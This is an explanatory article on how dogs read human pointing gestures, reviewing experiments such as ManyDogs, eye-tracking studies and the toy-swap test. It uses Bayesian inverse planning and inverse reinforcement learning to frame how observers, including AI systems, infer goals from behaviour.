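# How dogs misread human intentions, and what this shows about AI systems that infer human goals

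## How an observer reads a goal from behaviour

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do or signal. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing, and engineers have built machines that do it by calculation. An observer can predict a person's next move well and still be wrong about what the person wants, and dogs are the best-studied case of this.

In an experiment reported in *What or where* (Tauzin, Csík and colleagues, 2015), a person called a dog by name, looked at it and pointed at one of two toys. Then, while the dog watched, the person picked up both toys and turned round, so that the toys changed places. The dogs tended to go to the spot the person had indicated, where the other toy now lay. They behaved as though the gesture concerned a place, whereas most people would take its referent, the thing it is about, to be the toy. Until the toys moved, nobody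 watching could have known whether the gesture concerned the toy or the place, because both lay in the same direction.

### Reasoning backwards

Observers cannot see what someone wants, so they infer it by thinking of an aim that would have produced the scene. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a paper on computer vision, gives the example of a ketchup bottle standing upside down. Anyone who looks at it understands that somebody wanted gravity to bring the ketchup to the opening, though no pixel in the picture shows that wish.

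Psychologists model this as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and arrives at actions; an observer starts with actions and arrives at a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed a model of human observers along these lines. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the theorem about how evidence should change a probability, and *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) puts it in the form that suits goals:

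P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability that the observer gives to a goal after seeing the behaviour. The likelihood, P(behaviour | goal), is the probability that a person with that goal would have acted this way. The prior, P(goal), is the probability that the observer gave to the goal beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every goal under consideration, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

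Suppose an observer of the pointing person considers just two goals, "have the dog deal with that toy" and "have the dog go to that spot". A person with either goal would point in much the same way, so let the likelihood be 0.8 for both. If the observer's prior is 0.75 for the toy and 0.25 for the spot, multiplying by the likelihood gives 0.6 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The observer has learned nothing about toy versus spot, and would learn nothing from a thousand more such gestures. An observer with the opposite prior would still favour the spot by three to one after seeing the same gesture.

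These figures are an illustration, and Tauzin and colleagues did not describe their dogs in these terms. The rule is useful even if dogs don't multiply probabilities, because it specifies what any observer must already have before behaviour can be evidence of a goal.

### What the observer has to bring

An observer first needs a hypothesis space, the set of goals it can consider as explanations. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) models social inferences from descriptions in words. Its program computes the posterior exactly by going through each possible goal and then scaling the probabilities to sum to one. The result is exact only for the goals on the list. A missing goal gets no probability whatever the person does, and its share goes to the listed goals. This is a form of what statisticians call misspecification, in which none of the learner's hypotheses is true.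 If a dog could not consider "that toy, wherever it goes" as something a pointing person might mean, no amount of pointing would lead it to that interpretation. Whether dogs can consider it is a question for experiments.

Calculating the likelihood requires a model of how goals produce behaviour, and most models treat people as roughly rational. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a standard version, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost). The cost is that of the best plan for reaching the goal after that action, given what the agent believes about the world, and β is how reliably the agent picks the lower-cost option. Suppose the direct way to a goal costs 2 and a detour costs 4. A person with that goal takes the detour about 12 times in 100 if β is 1, and about once in 400 if β is 3. An observer who assumes β is 1 will therefore mildly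 doubt the goal after seeing the detour, while one who assumes β is 3 will almost rule it out if any rival goal explains the detour better.

An observer who expects competence will therefore misread clumsy agents. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave their program a model of agents who plan only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. The program could infer goals even from attempts that failed or doubled back, and it did better than methods without such a model. In an example from *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), a robot moves through a complicated space with a green door and an orange door. Standard inverse planning infers that the robot's goal is the green door, while people who look at the same picture often pick the orange one. A revised model, which allows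 for a bias in how predictable a plan is, came closer to the human answers.

A further assumption, usually left unstated, is that the agent and the observer share a model of the environment. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) states it explicitly. The assumption is fairly harmless for two people in a kitchen, but whether it holds for a person and a dog is much of what researchers disagree about.

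An observer also needs a prior, which is the probability it gives each goal before seeing any behaviour. In NIPE, a goal's prior is inversely proportional to its distance, so an object two steps away starts out three times as probable as one six steps away. Other observers will have different priors, and a living animal's presumably come from its evolution and its past. A dog that has spent years hearing "sit" and "go to your bed" might well start by expecting people to give orders. Children, by contrast, take a point to be about the object from very early on, according to Popular Science's *Why dogs usually can’t tell what you’re pointing at*.

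An observer's conceptual background is the stock of concepts, features and expectations it uses to interpret behaviour, and it affects every part of the formula. Its concepts limit the list of candidate goals. Its expectations supply the prior and much of the likelihood. The features it picks out determine what "the behaviour" was, which the formula takes as given. For example, one observer might register an arm extended toward a red ball where another registers a familiar voice followed by movement to the left. More observations will not automatically correct a faulty background, because the observer uses the same background to interpret them. They can shift a prior quite easily, but they do much less to help the observer infer a goal it never had in mind.

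### The machine version

Reward learning is training a machine to infer what people value from their behaviour, choices or feedback. One form of it, inverse reinforcement learning, is very close to the psychologists' inverse planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine looks for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine is given the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) discusses the two traditions together, and Baker and colleagues listed "inverse reinforcement learning" among the keywords of their 2009 paper on human observers. A machine of this kind also needs candidate goals, a model of human action and a prior, whether a programmer writes them down or training leaves them implicit. Few dog researchers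 draw the parallel with machines. The parallel is in the structure of the inference, and it does not show that dogs and machines make mistakes for the same reasons.

### The object-choice task

Most of the evidence about dogs and pointing comes from the object-choice task, in which an animal chooses between containers or objects after a person indicates one. *Do dogs get the point* (Kaminski and Nitzschner, 2013) describes the usual form of the task. The dog knows that one of the containers has food under it but has not seen which. A person then gives the dog a cue, most often by pointing.

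In *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023), 20 research sites ran the task to a single protocol. The experimenter puts a treat under one of two opaque cups behind a screen, removes the screen and slides the cups a metre apart. The experimenter then points across their body at the cup with the treat for two seconds, with the hand about 30 centimetres from it, and then looks at the floor. The dog has 25 seconds to touch a cup with its snout or a front paw, and it gets the treat only if it touches the right cup first. The handler holding the dog is supposed to keep their eyes shut to avoid giving the answer away. Handlers at 12 sites kept their eyes open, but dogs at sites where a handler could have seen the hiding place did no better than the rest.

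A dog might find the food by smell. To prevent this, the ManyDogs teams taped a treat inside both cups, and Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*, rubbed both bowls with sausage. The ManyDogs teams also ran odour-control trials with clean cups, food under one of them and no gesture. In these trials, the dogs chose correctly 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

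Bergquist and Horowitz (2026), in *From Control to Clue*, find the usual odour control inadequate. They note that only 56 of 481 studies of dog cognition from 2008 to 2018 mentioned odour controls, and that by the time the odour trials begin, a dog may have had 16 trials with a pointing human and may be waiting for the next point. In their own experiment, a scented string led from the correct cup toward the dog, and 48 dogs followed such trails, as well as ordinary points, at rates above chance. The usual control is therefore decent evidence that dogs do not solve the task by smell, but poor evidence that they could not. Bergquist and Horowitz's broader complaint is that the task suits human senses better than canine ones, which means that experimenters also bring a conceptual background to the task.

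A dog that guesses will be correct 50% of the time with two cups and 16.7% of the time with six, as in *Point-Following Among Dogs with Shared Orientation in a Radial Arm Maze* (2026). Eight trials with two cups are weak evidence about any one dog, because a dog that guesses will get six or more correct about one time in seven. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only at seven out of eight. A dog that always chooses the right-hand cup will also score about 50%, and 78% of the ManyDogs dogs clearly favoured one side.

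Studies with many dogs can detect much smaller effects. The 455 dogs in the main analysis chose the indicated cup on 53% of trials in one pointing condition and 52% in the other. Both figures are reliably above chance, but only slightly. Dogs that followed the point on 6 trials in 100 and guessed on the rest would also score 53%. Earlier studies had found much higher rates, and the ManyDogs researchers suspect that their brief, cross-body point, with no glance at the cup, was unusually hard to follow.

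The two conditions differed in whether the experimenter used ostensive cues, which are signals, such as eye contact or calling a name, that a message is meant for the receiver. According to *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024), the experimenter in the ostensive condition looked at the dog and said its name and "look!", while in the other condition the experimenter looked down and cleared their throat. Several smaller studies found that dogs respond more to a point after ostensive cues. If they do, the dog may take the cues as a sign that somebody intends to communicate, or the cues may just make it pay attention. *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs* sets out to separate these explanations. Even a dog that knows a message is meant for it may misunderstand the message. Völter and colleagues point out that sensitivity to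 ostensive cues leaves open whether the dog registers the place or the object.

### Coherent, confident and wrong

A dog may walk to the correct cup for any of four reasons. It may take the gesture as help, meaning "what you want is there" (the informative reading), or as an order, meaning "go there" (the directive reading). It may have learned that food tends to turn up near hands, and have no view about what the person wants. *Point-Following Among Dogs* adds an even simpler possibility, that an outstretched arm draws the dog's attention to one side of the room, which alone would raise scores above chance.

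Dogs and two-year-olds both pass the ordinary pointing task, but the same success can have different causes. Moore, Mueller and colleagues replaced pointing with a signal that neither dogs nor children would have met before. The experimenter pulled a central rope that lifted and shook one of two buckets, without pointing or looking at the bucket. Two-year-olds understood the act when she did it intentionally, but dogs did not.

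The claim that dogs systematically misread people means that their reading of people is coherent, confident and wrong. Success in the ordinary task doesn't show that their reading has any of these properties.

A reading is coherent if it predicts behaviour across different tasks, so it should be tested in settings unlike the original experiment. The ManyDogs researchers reasoned, for instance, that if dogs treat points as orders, more trainable dogs should follow them more. Owners' ratings of trainability did not predict the dogs' choices, but the dogs followed points so little that this is only weak evidence against the reading. A dog's score on odd-numbered trials was also almost unrelated to its score on even-numbered ones (a correlation of 0.07), so a group can show an average tendency without any particular dog having a stable reading.

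A dog's confidence in its reading of a gesture is harder to test than it looks. The dog is confident if it keeps its reading despite contrary evidence. The obvious experiment, letting the dog find out where the food is and then pointing somewhere else, tests this only if the dog takes the point to mean "the food is there". In that case, following the point means overriding the evidence of its own nose. If the dog takes the point to mean "go there", the smell of sausage in the other bowl has no bearing on what the person wants, and a dog that follows the point is being obedient. Testing the dog's confidence in this second reading would take contrary evidence about what the person wants. For example, the person could point at a toy again and again and be pleased only when the dog brings that toy, wherever it has moved.

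A dog's reading of a person is wrong if it differs from the person's intention in a situation where an experimenter can tell the two apart. The ordinary task can't separate them, because the food is in the place the person indicates. A dog that misreads the person gets the food exactly as often as one that reads them correctly, so the rewards don't correct its mistake. In the swap test, two objects change places after a person has indicated one, so the indicated object is no longer in the indicated place. The test still requires the person to have a definite intention. If the experimenter never cared which toy the dog chose, a dog that goes to the old spot has not followed the way people normally use pointing, but it is less clear that it has misread what anyone wanted.

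## The view that dogs understand what people mean to tell them

Several of the psychologists who first tested dogs on pointing concluded that dogs understand it much as people do. In their view, a dog that sees a person point recognises that the person is trying to tell it something and expects the gesture to refer to something. The strongest version adds that the dog takes the gesture as help (the informative reading). If that is right, dogs don't systematically misread pointing, and something else must explain why some dogs went to the old spot after the toys changed places.

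In *Human-like social skills in dogs?* (2005), Hare and Tomasello argued that dogs read human social behaviour better than our nearest primate relatives do, and that the skill is partly inherited. In their account, selection during domestication acted on the systems that control fear and aggression towards people, and the social skill evolved as a result. In *Comprehension of human communicative signs in pet dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2001), Soproni, Miklósi and colleagues also thought that dogs treat the object-choice task as communication, as children do, but they attributed this to experience, since pet dogs spend far more time with people than apes do. Whether the skill is inherited or learned, it may or may not involve understanding the person.

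### The early experiments

A dog can find the food without understanding what the person means, so early experimenters tried to rule out simpler explanations. One is that the dog learns during the test, because each treat teaches it to go where the hand is. Kaminski and Nitzschner answer that dogs succeed from the first trial onwards, although other researchers doubt how general this early success is. Another explanation is that the dog goes to whichever container the person is near. In some experiments, however, dogs still tended to choose the container the person pointed at when the person was walking towards the wrong one. The hand doesn't have to be close to the food either. Riedel, Buttelmann and colleagues (2006) list a point across the body, with the fingertip halfway between the containers, among the signals that dogs have used successfully.

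Dogs can also use signals that look unlike pointing. Moore, Mueller and colleagues review several in *Two-year-old children but not domestic dogs understand communicative intentions*. Dogs can follow an outstretched leg, use a marker on the right container to find food, and fetch a toy when a person holds up a copy of it. Their response to the copy is hard to explain as a habit of going where hands are, because the person isn't indicating any place. Yet dogs ignore a pointing stick or a mechanical arm, and they do worse with a marker when they haven't seen anyone put it there. A defender of the view could reply that a marker isn't obviously a message if the dog didn't see anyone place it, but a person who understood the game would probably wonder how it got there.

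Puppies of six to nine weeks also follow points well above chance, as do puppies that grew up in a litter with little human contact, according to studies cited by MacLean, Krupenye and Hare (2014) in *Dogs account for body orientation but not visual barriers*. *The early ontogeny of human-dog communication* (2008) reports that wolves are less skilful than dogs, even when hand-reared in the same surroundings. In *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021), dog puppies read human gestures better than wolf puppies, though the two did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control.

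This is decent evidence that domestication changed how dogs respond to people, but much weaker evidence about what dogs understand. The dog puppies in the 2021 comparison were also more attracted to people and made more eye contact with them. An animal that watches people closely will pick up more of their gestures whether or not it knows what the gestures are for.

### A message about something

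Supporters of the view therefore need evidence that dogs treat a gesture as a message, and that they take the message to be about something. For the first part, they cite dogs' responses to ostensive cues, such as eye contact. Téglás, Gergely and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs' gaze following is tuned to human communicative signals*, showed dogs videos of a person turning towards one of two objects and recorded their eye movements. The dogs followed the person's gaze more often when the person had first looked straight at them and addressed them. An arbitrary attention-getter that highlighted the person's head did not work as well, so the effect seems to involve more than making the dog alert. Infants behave similarly, and Téglás and colleagues credited dogs with a social competence that works like an infant's. Dogs, like infants, also follow a pointing gesture less when the person's gaze is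 distracted.

Soproni and colleagues tested whether dogs expect a person's gaze to be directed at something. The experimenter either turned towards the correct bowl and nodded at it, or turned to the same side but looked at the space above the bowl. Both movements show the direction of the food, so a dog that needs only a direction should succeed with either. The dogs followed the gaze only when it was directed at the bowl. In an earlier study, children had shown the same pattern but chimpanzees had not. The dogs had first received some training with pointing, and they might have learned to associate a lowered head with food. Even so, the result counts against the idea that dogs simply go whichever way a person turns.

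Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice*, went further and had an experimenter point at nothing. Before each trial, some of their 48 dogs found food on the floor of the test room and others found none. Dog and experimenter then left, waited a minute and came back. The experimenter stood where the food had been, called the dog's name, pointed at an empty patch of floor and said "da!" (German for "there!") while looking back and forth between the dog and the patch. With other dogs, the experimenter did everything except point.

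Dogs that had found food searched longer on the side the person indicated, while dogs that had found none showed no such preference. Scheider and colleagues concluded that dogs expect a point to refer to something when they have some reason to. They did not use Bayes' rule, but in its terms, finding food in the room would raise a dog's prior for "there is something over there", so the same gesture would lead it to a different conclusion. An order to go somewhere would apply whether or not there was food in the room.

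This conclusion calls for caution because the statistical test of whether finding food changed the effect of the point on where the dogs searched was not significant. The conclusion rests instead on combining two simpler comparisons. Scheider and colleagues also counted a dog as searching only when it lowered its nose to the ground. When they counted how often the dogs sat or lay down, they found that after a point the dogs did this more often on the indicated side, whether or not they had found food. So dogs with no reason to expect food may still have responded to the point, but without sniffing. Scheider and colleagues also note that a dog might simply have learned to follow hands when food is around.

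The experimenter's tone of voice also affected the dogs' behavior. After the experimenter pointed, dogs searched more if the "da!" was high-pitched and friendly. A commanding "da!" made them spend longer sitting or lying down, whether or not the experimenter pointed. The friendly voice may just have excited them, but dogs would behave in much the same way if they took only the commanding tone as an order.

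### What dogs look at when a person points

In the eye-tracking study by Völter and colleagues, 20 pet dogs wore goggles with one camera aimed at the right eye and another at the scene ahead. Their owners had spent weeks getting them used to the equipment. The experimenter knelt about 1.7 metres away, behind two covered bowls 1.4 metres apart. On every trial she first gave ostensive cues by looking at the dog and calling its name. Then she pointed at the bowl with the food, looked at it, did both, pretended to throw a ball towards that bowl, or kept looking at the dog. Each dog had six trials of each kind, and a blindfolded handler released it to choose a bowl.

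| What the experimenter did | Proportion of correct choices | Reliably above chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed and looked | 0.72 | Yes |
| Pointed | 0.64 | Yes |
| Looked | 0.57 | No |
| Pretended to throw a ball | 0.50 | No |
| Gave no cue | 0.42 | No |

Eight of the 20 dogs got all six trials right when the experimenter pointed and looked. A dog that was guessing would do that about once in every 64 sets of six trials.

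The fake throw is the important control because it closely resembles pointing. The experimenter has just addressed the dog, and her arm always moves towards the bowl with the food. But people don't throw balls to tell each other where things are. If dogs succeed with pointing only because a moving arm draws them to one side, they should do about as well with the throw.

The throw drew the dogs' eyes to that side about as much as pointing did, but their gaze then tended to stop short of the bowl, and they chose no better than chance. When the experimenter pointed and looked, the dogs' gaze moved from her hand to the correct bowl more often than it did after the throw, and they looked at the bowl for longer. Dogs chose correctly on 72% of trials when they had looked at the right bowl during the signal, and on 54% when they hadn't. Völter and colleagues infer that dogs are sensitive to pointing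 as a reference to something.

That inference is reasonable, but the control is not a perfect match. The pointing hand stayed within 15 to 30 centimetres of the bowl for three seconds, while the throwing hand went straight back behind the experimenter. A dog that has just seen a ball may also be waiting for it. The throw therefore shows that a sideways movement isn't enough, but not that a hand resting near a bowl would fail to attract a dog if nobody meant anything by it. In a direct comparison, only pointing and looking together reliably outperformed the throw. Pointing alone did not, which may reflect the small number of dogs.

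It is also unclear why adding gaze helped. The two signals might reinforce each other as parts of one message, or their separate effects might just add up. Völter and colleagues also suggest that dogs may simply find it hard to look away from someone who is staring at them. When the experimenter turned to the bowl, she broke eye contact, which may have made it easier for the dogs to look at her hand.

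### Unwilling or unable

Understanding a message is one case of understanding what somebody intends, so the view would be stronger if dogs could also tell intentions apart when nobody is signalling. Psychologists test this by having a person fail to hand over food in different ways. A teasing person holds the food out and snatches it back, while a clumsy person keeps dropping it. The dog gets no food either way, so a dog that attends only to outcomes should treat the two people alike. A dog that understands the difference has more reason to wait for the clumsy person.

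Schünemann and colleagues ran this test with 51 dogs in 2021. The dogs walked round a barrier to the person sooner when the person was clumsy, or when something blocked the opening, than when the person was teasing. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, saw problems with the set-up. The clumsy person's food fell on the floor, which alone might have attracted the dogs. The person also said "oops!" or "ha-ha!", and the dogs may have learned at home what usually follows those sounds.

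In their own version, a masked and silent experimenter offered 48 dogs slices of sausage through holes in a clear panel, and any slice she dropped rolled down a ramp back to her. The dogs stayed near the panel longer and looked away less when she was clumsy than when she teased them. Computer tracking with eight cameras showed that they also roamed over less of the room, so the difference doesn't depend on how a human observer scored the videos. A second group of 48 dogs also spent longer away from a teasing person than from a clumsy one.

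The third condition, in which a sheet of plastic covered the holes, fits this view less well. A person behind a blocked hole is as willing as a clumsy one, yet the dogs spent more time away from the panel than they did with the teaser. They often went round to the side, where only wire mesh separated them from the experimenter, so they may have been looking for another way to get the food. That would make sense if they understood that the person was willing, but it would make just as much sense if they were thinking only about the sausage.

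In the second experiment, one person teased the dogs and another was clumsy, and the dogs later showed no reliable preference for either. They approached the clumsy person first 47% of the time, and when the two people pointed at different bowls, they chose the clumsy person's bowl 46% of the time. Dogs that had worked out who was willing to feed them might be expected to favor the clumsy person. But both people had also successfully fed the dogs between the failures, which may have blurred any difference in reputation.

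Völter and colleagues conclude that the dogs acted as if they understood the intentions, but say this does not show that dogs represent intentions. Pet dogs have presumably eaten plenty of food that people dropped and had plenty taken away, so they could have learned what usually follows each movement. The result is therefore good evidence that dogs notice differences that go with different intentions, but fairly weak evidence about how they interpret those differences.

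### What the person can see

Hare, one of the view's main proponents, helped find a clear limit to it. People interpret a gesture partly by considering what the person making it can see. If someone points vaguely towards two boxes and a screen hides one of them from that person, they probably mean the other box. MacLean and colleagues tested whether dogs reason this way.

In a simpler first experiment, two people pointed at different cups, and on 58% of trials 40 dogs followed the person facing them rather than the one with her back turned. The preference is small but reliable. Dogs may have learned it during the experiment, because the person facing them always pointed to the correct cup and the other always pointed to the empty one.

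Then a person stood to one side and pointed along a line that ran through two buckets. With no screen, dogs chose the nearer bucket 83% of the time. This rose to 90% when a screen hid the farther bucket from the person, as one would expect if dogs considered the person's view. But they might also have been reluctant to go behind a screen. MacLean and colleagues therefore moved the screen to hide the nearer bucket, which should have sent dogs to the farther one, but they chose the nearer bucket 96% of the time, compared with 93% without a screen.

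In the last experiment, the person sat equally far from both containers and pointed at the floor between them. One container had a clear screen in front of it and the other had an opaque screen. In 48% of trials, the dogs chose the container the person could see. The same dogs followed an ordinary point in 74% of trials, so they hadn't lost interest in pointing.

Dogs can do better with words than with pointing. In an earlier experiment that MacLean and colleagues describe, a person who could see only one of two toys told dogs to fetch, and the dogs tended to bring the toy the person could see. Perhaps pointing draws a dog to a place so strongly that the dog doesn't consider anything else. MacLean and colleagues favour the explanation that dogs can follow gestures and can, to some extent, tell what people see, but don't combine the two abilities as children do.

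The rope-and-bucket experiment by Moore and colleagues shows another limit. Two-year-olds found the toy 72% of the time when the experimenter pulled the rope on purpose, but were near chance when she pretended to fall over and pull it by accident. Her purpose made no difference to how well dogs performed. They did worse when she made eye contact and gave a friendly call (about 48% correct) than when she ignored them (66%). But when she also pointed and glanced, they were correct 84% of the time.

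A defender can say that the dogs recognised that a message was coming and were waiting for someone to point. That's plausible, but it would mean that dogs recognise messages only in certain forms, mostly ones that involve a visible human body. A two-year-old seems to understand that almost any deliberate act can carry a message.

The best evidence for the view is that dogs respond to pointing as something addressed to them and directed at a particular thing or place. This doesn't show that dogs understand pointing as an attempt to inform them, because an order can also be addressed to a dog and directed at a particular bowl, and a dog that intends to obey will look at the bowl too.

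## The view that dogs take gestures as orders to go somewhere

Kaminski and Nitzschner think the best explanation of the evidence is that dogs may treat gestures as "imperative directives ordering them where to go", whereas a person would see them as offering information. Topál and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2009.

Kaminski and Nitzschner speculate that domestication gave dogs an "instructional stance", a phrase they credit to a colleague. They base the idea on the "pedagogical stance" that the psychologists Csibra and Gergely propose for human infants. According to Csibra and Gergely, infants are innately sensitive to ostensive cues. These cues alert the infant that something relevant is coming, and the infant expects it to concern an object. This doesn't require the infant to think about the teacher's mind. A dog with an instructional stance would respond to the same cues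 but expect an instruction about where to move.

### Bred to follow directions

People who hunt or herd with dogs have to use signals to steer them from a distance. Kaminski and Nitzschner suggest that people bred from the dogs that responded best to these signals, and that a dog doing this work only had to go where the person wanted and didn't need to know why.

In Hare and Tomasello's rival account, dogs' social skill is a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. This account predicts that dogs should be unusually good at social reasoning in general, but they seem to be better than other species mainly at following human signals. Dogs steal less forbidden food when a person is watching, but many other mammals can also tell whether somebody is paying attention. When a person who had seen only one of two toys put in place asked for a toy, dogs took no account of which one the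 person knew about.

The best evidence for the by-product account comes from Siberian foxes. Breeders selected one group for tameness over several generations, and its pups followed pointing better than pups from an unselected group. Kaminski and Nitzschner reply that the experimenter's hand was close to the correct cup, and that the breeders had selected foxes for calmly approaching a hand, so the tame pups may just have gone to the hand. Among dogs, breeds that work closely with people follow pointing better than breeds that work independently. We would expect this difference if people had selected dogs they could steer, although both groups do better than chance.

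The breeding argument makes the directive reading plausible but can't establish it. A shepherd who keeps the dog that goes left on command doesn't know how the dog understands the signal. Such breeding would be at least as likely to favour a dog that understood the shepherd's purpose, since that dog could also cope when the sheep moved. The fact that a simple mechanism would have been enough only justifies giving that mechanism a higher prior.

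### Force and content

The directive reading makes two claims that are easy to confuse, one about a gesture's force and one about its content. Philosophers of language use "force" for what a speaker is doing with an utterance and "content" for what the utterance is about. "The door is shut" and "Shut the door!" are about the same door, but a speaker normally uses the first to inform and the second to command. Gestures have force too. In *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others*, Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006) note that infants point to get an adult to do something and to share their interest in something. From their own experiments, they add that infants also point to tell an adult where to find an object the adult is looking for.

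| | The gesture concerns a place | The gesture concerns an object |
|---|---|---|
| **It informs** | "What you want is over there" | "That is the thing you want" |
| **It commands** | "Go there" | "Fetch that" |

An animal can be right about a gesture's force (whether it is an order or information) and wrong about its content (what it is about), or the reverse. Suppose a person points at a ball because they want the dog to bring it, and the ball then rolls away. A dog that runs to where the ball was has understood that the person wants it to do something, but not what the order was about. Now suppose a person points at a box to let the dog know there is a biscuit inside. A dog that brings the person the box has identified the right object but mistaken the gesture for an order.

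Evidence about what dogs think a gesture refers to therefore does little to show whether they take it as an order or as information. In the toy-swapping experiment by Tauzin and colleagues, dogs tended to go to the old spot, but they would also do that if they took the point as friendly information about a place. To find out whether dogs take pointing as an order, an experimenter has to vary something that would change their response to an order but not to information.

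### Pointing and checking a watch

*How dogs know when communication is intended for them* (Kaminski, Schulz and Tomasello, 2012) first tests whether dogs notice that a gesture is a message. The experimenter wore a watch on each wrist and sat behind two cups, with a clock on the wall to either side. In some trials she made eye contact with the dog, pointed across her body at the correct cup, and looked back and forth between the dog and the cup. In others she extended the same arm and finger in the same direction but looked back and forth between her watch and the clock, as if checking the time. Each of the 26 dogs had six trials of each kind.

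The dogs followed the real point more often than the watch-checking movement, and only the real point led them to the food more often than chance. The arm moved in much the same way in both cases, so the dogs weren't simply following an arm. They may have recognised one movement as a message, but eye contact may also have just made them more alert, as Kaminski and colleagues acknowledge. The movements also differed in where the experimenter's head turned, which was towards the cup in one case and towards a clock in the other.

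Another experiment showed that dogs can follow pointing without eye contact. The experimenter sat with her back to the dog, called out a name and pointed. Dogs chose correctly 68% of the time when she called their own name, and about as often when she called "Franzi", an arbitrary name. Perhaps dogs assume that a gesture is for them unless something suggests otherwise. The informative and directive readings predict these results equally well.

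### Gestures meant for somebody else

If a person tells a friend that the biscuits are in the left-hand tin, anyone who overhears also learns where the biscuits are. If the person instead tells the friend to go and stand by the tin, an eavesdropper has no reason to move. So a dog should use a point addressed to somebody else if it takes pointing as information, but ignore it if it takes pointing as an order.

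Kaminski and colleagues tested this with 96 dogs, 24 in each of four groups. In one group, the experimenter showed the food to a person sitting beside her, addressed that person by name, and then pointed at or looked at the correct container while glancing back at the person. She never looked at the dog. In another group, she called the dog's name but kept looking at a green cardboard box, as if it had distracted her.

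| What the experimenter did | Correct when she pointed | Correct when she only looked |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the dog and used its name | 79% | 60% |
| Looked at the dog and used another name | 74% | 63% |
| Used the dog's name but looked at the box | 73% | 49% |
| Addressed the other person | 65% | 51% |

Kaminski and Nitzschner later wrote that dogs did not use gestures meant for the other person. That is true of the experimenter's gaze, but the dogs still followed her pointing more often than chance. They scored 79% when she addressed them, which a dog would achieve by following the point on about 58 trials in 100 and guessing on the rest. They scored 65% when she addressed somebody else, which would require following it on only about 31. Addressing somebody else therefore roughly halved the dogs' following. The drop should have been smaller if dogs took pointing purely as information,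 and larger if they took it purely as an order.

Children do use gestures meant for others. In *One-year-olds' understanding of nonverbal gestures directed to a third person* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009), infants watched one adult show another where a toy was. Kaminski, Schulz and Tomasello report that 18-month-olds then found the toy but 14-month-olds did not, whereas Kaminski and Nitzschner write in their review that 14-month-olds could find it. Either way, children seem to treat such gestures as useful information before age two.

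The comparison with children only slightly favours the directive reading. The dogs' scores when the experimenter addressed another person did not differ reliably from their scores when she was looking at the box, so the lack of eye contact may have mattered more than who the message was for. Kaminski and colleagues also suggest that children can imagine themselves in anybody's role in a conversation and that dogs may be unable to. A dog with that limitation could understand every pointing gesture addressed to it as help and still learn little from one addressed to a stranger.

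Puppies aged six to ten weeks, still living with their mothers, chose correctly 59% of the time when the experimenter pointed for them and 54% when she pointed for another person. Only the higher score was reliably above chance. Kaminski and Nitzschner cite this result as evidence that dogs don't have to learn to ignore gestures meant for others, but the two scores are too close to be good evidence that the puppies ignored those gestures.

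### Fetching what a person wants

In these experiments the person was trying to help. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) instead used pointing as a real order. The experimenter wanted one of two everyday objects, such as a sponge or a leather case, which lay behind the animal and out of her reach. She pointed at the object she wanted from about 2.4 metres away, looked back and forth between it and the animal, and said "Give it to me!" in a stern voice. The animal got food only if it handed over the right object.

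The 32 dogs took the right object on 70% of trials, and 24 of them did so on their first trial. The 20 chimpanzees scored 51%, though they handed over one object or the other on nearly every trial, so they evidently knew that the experimenter wanted something. Kirchhofer and colleagues had thought chimpanzees might fail the usual task because they don't expect anybody to help them find food. If so, the chimpanzees should have done better when the experimenter demanded an object, but they didn't. The dogs were a select group, since another 41 had dropped out because they would not fetch or lost interest.

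The dogs had to turn their backs on the experimenter to reach the objects, so they weren't just walking towards her hand. They can evidently act on an order that a person means to be about an object. But a dog that understood the order as "go there and bring back what you find" would have earned the same food as one that understood "bring me the sponge", because the sponge stayed where it was. Following a real order also doesn't show that dogs take a gesture as an order when a person is only trying to help.

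Grassmann, Kaminski and Tomasello (2012), in *How two word-trained dogs integrate pointing and naming*, tested words and pointing separately with two Border collies. Paddy knew the names of about 60 objects, and Betsy knew 300. The experimenter laid six objects in a row, 30 centimetres apart, and asked for one. When she used a familiar name without pointing, Paddy fetched the right object 89% of the time and Betsy 94%. When she pointed and just said "Fetch it", Paddy was right 51% of the time and Betsy 35%, which is above chance but much worse than they did with names.

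In some trials, the experimenter said a new word while pointing at a familiar toy that lay next to an unfamiliar one. People often assume that a new word refers to an object they have no name for. On that assumption, the word indicated the unfamiliar toy while the experimenter pointed at the familiar one. The dogs first touched the familiar toy in 17 of 23 trials, but they fetched the unfamiliar one in 13 of the 23. Two-year-olds in a similar conflict choose the object being pointed at. When the experimenter said a familiar word and pointed at an unfamiliar toy, the results were less clear. The dogs first touched the named toy in 11 of 22 trials and the toy she was pointing at in 9, and they fetched the named toy in 15.

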